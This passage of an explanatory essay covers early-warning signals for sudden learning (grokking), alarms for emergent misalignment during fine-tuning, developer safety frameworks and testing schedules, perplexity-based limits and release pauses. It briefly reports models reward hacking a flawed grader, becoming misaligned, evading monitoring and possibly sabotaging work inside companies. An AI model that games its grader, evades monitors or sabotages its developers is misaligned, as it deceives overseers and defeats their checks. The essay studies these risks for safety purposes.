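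Notsawo and colleagues also had trouble determining which networks never grok. They estimated how long generalisation should take for a given amount of data, and gave up on a network if it had not generalised within 1,000 steps after that point. They acknowledge that such a network might have generalised later.

The curvature signal gives the longest warning, but its alarm is a poor guide to when the jump will come. Xu trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. At one learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500 in two networks, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Another network grokked without setting off the alarm.

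Xu emphasises that the lead grows faster than the time to grokking, so slow runs get proportionally more warning. In three types of task, the lead was proportional to the time to grokking raised to a power between 1.13 and 1.27. But an alarm that always sounded at the same early step would show the same pattern, because its lead would be the time to grokking minus a constant, and a power law fitted to such leads has an exponent above 1. The power law also can't be used to forecast the jump, because calculating the lead requires knowing when the jump happens.

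Xu reports no false alarms in six networks trained without weight decay. The evidence given is that none of the six grokked, but the alarm could still have gone off. In similar networks learning arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold without any grokking. This is well above the tenfold rise the alarm requires, although these networks may not have reached the minimum level it also requires.

There is better evidence that curvature plays some part in grokking. When Xu suppressed the part of each update outside the few directions in which the weights mainly moved, grokking was delayed or prevented in all three types of task. But a signal can be connected to the cause of a jump and still give poor warning of it, as Howe's trap showed.

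Golwala's geometric signal was more consistent, preceding the jump by 500 to 1,300 steps in eight runs that grokked at around step 5,000. But the lead depended on how much data the network had. In single runs, the signal came 3,400 steps before the jump when the network trained on 20% of the table, 500 steps after it at 40%, and at the same step at 50%. Golwala compared the signal with two other internal measures but not with the loss on the same test items, the comparison that exposed the weakness of rank correlation in Howe's experiment.

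Golwala also cut the learning rate tenfold when the alarm sounded, and two of three networks then did not grok within 20,000 steps. This suggests that an alarm can give a developer time to prevent a jump. A planned cut in the learning rate could also turn a correct alarm into a false one by preventing the jump.

Of these four studies, only that of Wang and colleagues reports both lead times and false alarms. Its signal ranks a randomly chosen grokking run above a randomly chosen non-grokking run 93% of the time, but the alarm was less reliable than that figure suggests. At the chosen threshold, it sounded in four of the five grokking runs and six of the 12 others, so most alarms were false. A looser rule caught all five grokking runs but also sounded in 11 of the 12 others, while a stricter one reduced the false alarms to three but missed three of the grokking runs. In a second group of runs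 with different random starts, the chosen rule missed every network that grokked.

Changes inside a network do not always come before changes in its score, so some internal measures cannot give early warning at any threshold. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) track the average distance between a network's representations of neighbouring numbers, which changes almost exactly in step with the test loss. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found that the number of independent directions these representations use keeps shrinking for more than 10,000 steps after grokking. By contrast, Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of circular structure, like the structure Nanda and colleagues found, settled about 1,700 steps before grokking.

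### Warning of a change in conduct

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm for emergent misalignment in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They identified seven directions in each model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction and used those distances to estimate how often it would give misaligned answers. The alarm sounded when the estimate passed 6%.

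The alarm was very accurate at individual checkpoints. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints at which the model was above 6%, and sounded at 2.0% of the others. But its median lead was zero in the 24 runs that became misaligned. It sounded before the change in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The alarm takes few resources to detect misalignment that has already appeared, and Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it to decide when to run more resource-intensive tests of conduct.

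This alarm also missed cases when the training setup changed. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set, it missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nghiem and colleagues' main version missed every misaligned checkpoint. After they refitted it to that model, it missed 16%. The alarm also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

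Reward hacking may give more warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that a model got better at recognising what a flawed grader would accept before it began to cheat often. It is unclear how long such a warning would last, because the same starting model can begin cheating at very different times under different training recipes, according to *SimHack* (2026).

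### An ability that nobody has named

Other researchers could remedy some weaknesses of Howe's study. It is a preprint by a single author, who designed the languages, the alarms and the trap, and published the predictions in a personal code repository instead of registering them with a third party. But Howe reports many failed predictions alongside the successes, and all the experiments ran on one ordinary graphics card, so repeating them would be inexpensive. Researchers could also test whether the results hold in larger models.

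A harder problem is that researchers knew how copying works, and which component forms first, before Howe began. For most abilities that developers worry about, such as planning a cyberattack, nobody knows of an equivalent component. Developers of the largest models also train each one only once, so they have no set of 30 similar runs in which to find a precursor or fit a forecast window. Howe suggests measuring false alarms in extra training runs with the ability blocked, and considers this possible in principle for models of any size.

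All of this assumes that someone has already identified the ability. This is the most important limit for unforeseen dangerous abilities, because no one can define the event, look for a precursor or build a blocked run without knowing which ability to test. The combined alarm that survived the trap also needs a test of the ability itself, to detect its first faint signs.

Only a general signal, such as curvature, could then give warning. These signals have the weakest record on false alarms, and they would be harder to interpret in a large language model. A grokking network has one rule left to learn, so an alarm can refer to only one thing. If a language model learns thousands of skills during training, as Michaud and colleagues propose, a general alarm might sound almost constantly, or the changes might blur together so that it never sounded. Even a correct alarm would not show whether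 the model was about to learn a dangerous skill or a trivial one.

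## How developers watch for dangerous abilities during training

AI companies look for dangerous abilities mainly by testing for them. They might measure how much help a model gives with making a biological weapon, for instance, and repeat the test on later models. The worry about sudden learning is that an ability could arrive between two tests and do harm before anyone finds it. That argument makes four claims:

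1. A model gains a dangerous ability within a short stretch of training.
2. The curve that its developers watch doesn't show the ability coming.
3. No other signal shows it coming either.
4. Harm can follow before the developers respond.

In the influential paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued that the loss curve doesn't show when a new ability is about to appear. They observed that loss falls predictably as companies add data and computing power, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. A company can therefore be confident that a larger model will be better, and have good reason to pay for it, without knowing what the model will be able to do. Much of their evidence compares models of different sizes rather than stages in the training of one model.

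In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to extend to many new fields at once but the training that made it behave well fails to carry over. If he is right, early warning might not be enough, because developers would also need a way to keep the system behaving well as its abilities grow.

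Others expect people to see progress coming. Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a smaller but still large effect. This claim is about successive systems, so a single model could still gain an ability in an afternoon. But if a weaker model had already shown part of the ability, developers would at least know what to test for.

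The evidence for the four claims is uneven. Researchers have recorded abrupt rises in ability in small networks and in some reinforcement learning, and an average loss can hide a rare skill. The claim that no other signal exists is too strong for a known ability, since Howe could forecast when small networks would learn to copy. It is more plausible for an ability nobody has thought of. Whether harm follows depends largely on what a company does with a model before and after testing it.

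### Rules on when to test

Several companies have published safety frameworks, policies that name dangerous levels of ability, called thresholds, and the safeguards that each one calls for. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first versions tied tests to effective compute, which is the amount of computing in a training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Later versions leave more to judgement:

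| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months | 2026: report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models |
| OpenAI | 2023: test before, during and after training, including after every twofold increase in effective compute | 2025: test before releases that could reach a threshold, and run automated tests more often |
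| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | 2025: test the most powerful models regularly and, where appropriate, assess risks before and during training |

Anthropic's early policy also set a safety margin, with the alarm meant to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. If a model with 1 unit of effective compute just failed to set off the alarm, it should not reach the threshold before 6 units, and Anthropic would test it again at 4.

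This works only if the test scores show how far a model is from the threshold, and they did not. Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, reports that a 2024 review found that tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company's methods also could not predict such margins with confidence. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that it might need numerical predictions in future. Its judgement therefore depended on models not gaining abilities suddenly.

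The same review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. The company responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that its staff would not have to rush. Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. A hurried test can miss an ability the model already has, so testing more often is not always better.

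The July 2026 version schedules reports rather than tests. Besides its regular reports, Anthropic promises an analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Anthropic names no fixed margin and says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research.

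Google DeepMind's framework has alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI uses indicator thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that prompt a closer look. OpenAI also requires safeguards before release for abilities it classes as "High", and during development too for those it classes as "Critical". A sudden rise in a High ability during training therefore matters less, as long as a good test follows before release.

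Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after an alarm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its 2026 policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. But it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

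Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and sudden learning would leave them most exposed to such risks. The scores measure written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

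### The chance of catching a rise

How often a developer needs to test depends on how long a rise takes. Let τ be the rise time and d the time between tests. If the rise is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, then

chance that a test falls within the rise = τ / d, when τ is less than d

If a score takes at least as long to rise as the interval between tests, at least one test always falls within the rise. With tests every ten days, a five-day rise has a 50% chance of falling entirely between two tests, in which case no one sees an intermediate score.

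A test in the middle of a rise is still no use as a warning if the model is already dangerous by then. A safety margin addresses this by setting the alarm at a lower score. Suppose a score climbs in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the model becomes dangerous at 80%, and the developer sets the alarm at 40%. The rise time covers the 80 points from 10% to 90%, so the 40 points between alarm and danger take τ/2. The chance that a test falls between them is τ/(2d), or 100% if that comes to more than 1. With tests every ten days, this gives:

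| Rise time | Chance that a test falls within the rise | Time between alarm level and dangerous level | Chance that a test falls between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100% | 30 days | 100% |
| 10 days | 100% | 5 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 10% | 12 hours | 5% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 30 minutes | 0.2% |

The margin works well for the slowest rise, where the developer always gets at least 20 days of warning, but for the one-day rise the developer usually gets none. Lowering the alarm threshold further, to 20%, would extend the gap from 30 days to 45 for the slowest rise, but only from 12 hours to 18 for the one-day rise. It would also cause more false alarms, because more models would reach 20% and go no further.

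Testing every hour would catch the one-day rise and leave at least 11 hours to respond. A developer could run a short automated test that often, but not one in which experts spend weeks working with the model. A test partway through pretraining can also give a falsely low score, because the model has not yet had the reinforcement learning that might teach it to use what it knows.

More precise measurement would help too. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, recommends it partly because it reduces the need for large safety margins. Part of a margin is there only to cover errors in the test. A finer score may also show that an apparent jump was gradual, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with arithmetic, though it can't make a truly sudden rise any slower.

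In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that tests for this ability would catch a step change in advance. A score below the threshold is evidence about the model tested, but it helps predict the next model's ability only if that ability has been growing gradually.

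### Jumps between releases

Recent results seem to support both sides. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. But according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, although one of its recent models had scored above the trend.

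These results are compatible, because scores on a single test can jump while overall ability grows steadily. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, benchmark scores usually stay near the minimum while most of the problems are too hard, then rise, and finally level off near the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%.

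A small calculation shows how steady growth could produce a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose the odds that a new model solves a problem, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, double every month:

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% | 72% |

The score rises 6 points in the first three months and 48 in the last three, even though the rate of doubling stays the same. The calculation shows that the two published figures could arise without a sudden change, but not that the models actually improved this way.

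Broad indexes average many tests at different stages of this cycle, so they rise more smoothly, but their pace can still change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *Over eight months of progress in two* applies the same index to Claude Mythos Preview and estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

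These figures don't show how fast any model learned, because each model has only one score, taken at the end of its training. Suppose one model finishes at 1% and the next, after a run of 100 days, at 70%. The published scores would be the same whether the second model climbed steadily from day 10 to day 90 or jumped on day 60. The two models probably also differ in size, data and training methods, so the difference between their scores doesn't trace the learning of a single model. A steadily rising index doesn't rule out sudden learning either, since scores on its tests could jump at different times, just as the five invented learners jumped at different times while their average rose by ten points a block. Only tests of many checkpoints from one run could show whether a model learned gradually or suddenly.

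The increase in ability between releases matters most to people outside the company. Someone defending a computer network against AI-assisted attacks faces each new model at its final level of ability, however gradually that ability developed during training.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of safeguard, limits on the models themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more generally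 for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose a model predicts four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so either can be calculated from the other. Stanciuc puts OpenAI's own perplexity figures at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these must be values of the loss. If they are in nats per token, perplexity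 fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or less.

A developer can easily calculate the measure throughout pretraining, and it does not reach a maximum as benchmarks do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

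But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to using it as the basis for a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this objection, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
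|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining.

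In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast over time as the best scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, limiting perplexity could slow progress by roughly half at most.

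Kaplan also objects that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data and models divide text into tokens in different ways.

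Reinforcement learning is a particularly bad stage to leave out when the concern is sudden learning. Sun and colleagues' factory model went from almost complete failure to almost complete success during that stage. Its pretraining loss could not have shown the change because it was fixed before the stage began. Even within pretraining, the loss measures how good a model is overall but not which skills it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote of OpenAI's graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Although a limit on perplexity would not give warning of any particular ability, it could still slow the arrival of unknown abilities and give people more time to study each generation of models.

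### Making time to respond

Alongside the loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two still depend on tests that could come too late. Faisal links them to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that could help even without warning. Under the proposal, companies would wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. If an ability appeared suddenly on the last day of training, testers would still have that time to find it.

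A waiting period cannot prevent harm during training. In reinforcement learning, models may write and run code or use other tools, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers two safeguards during training: monitoring models and running them in sandboxes, which are closed-off computer systems. It also lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that abilities and conduct "might change suddenly with scale".

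Companies can also pause before any warning sign appears. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Faisal adds that the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. The delay postpones any abilities the next model would have gained, whether suddenly or gradually. The pause in releases protects the public from misuse but does not by itself restrict use inside the company, where Anthropic, in its own policy, expects the risk of sabotage by AI systems to be greatest in the near term.
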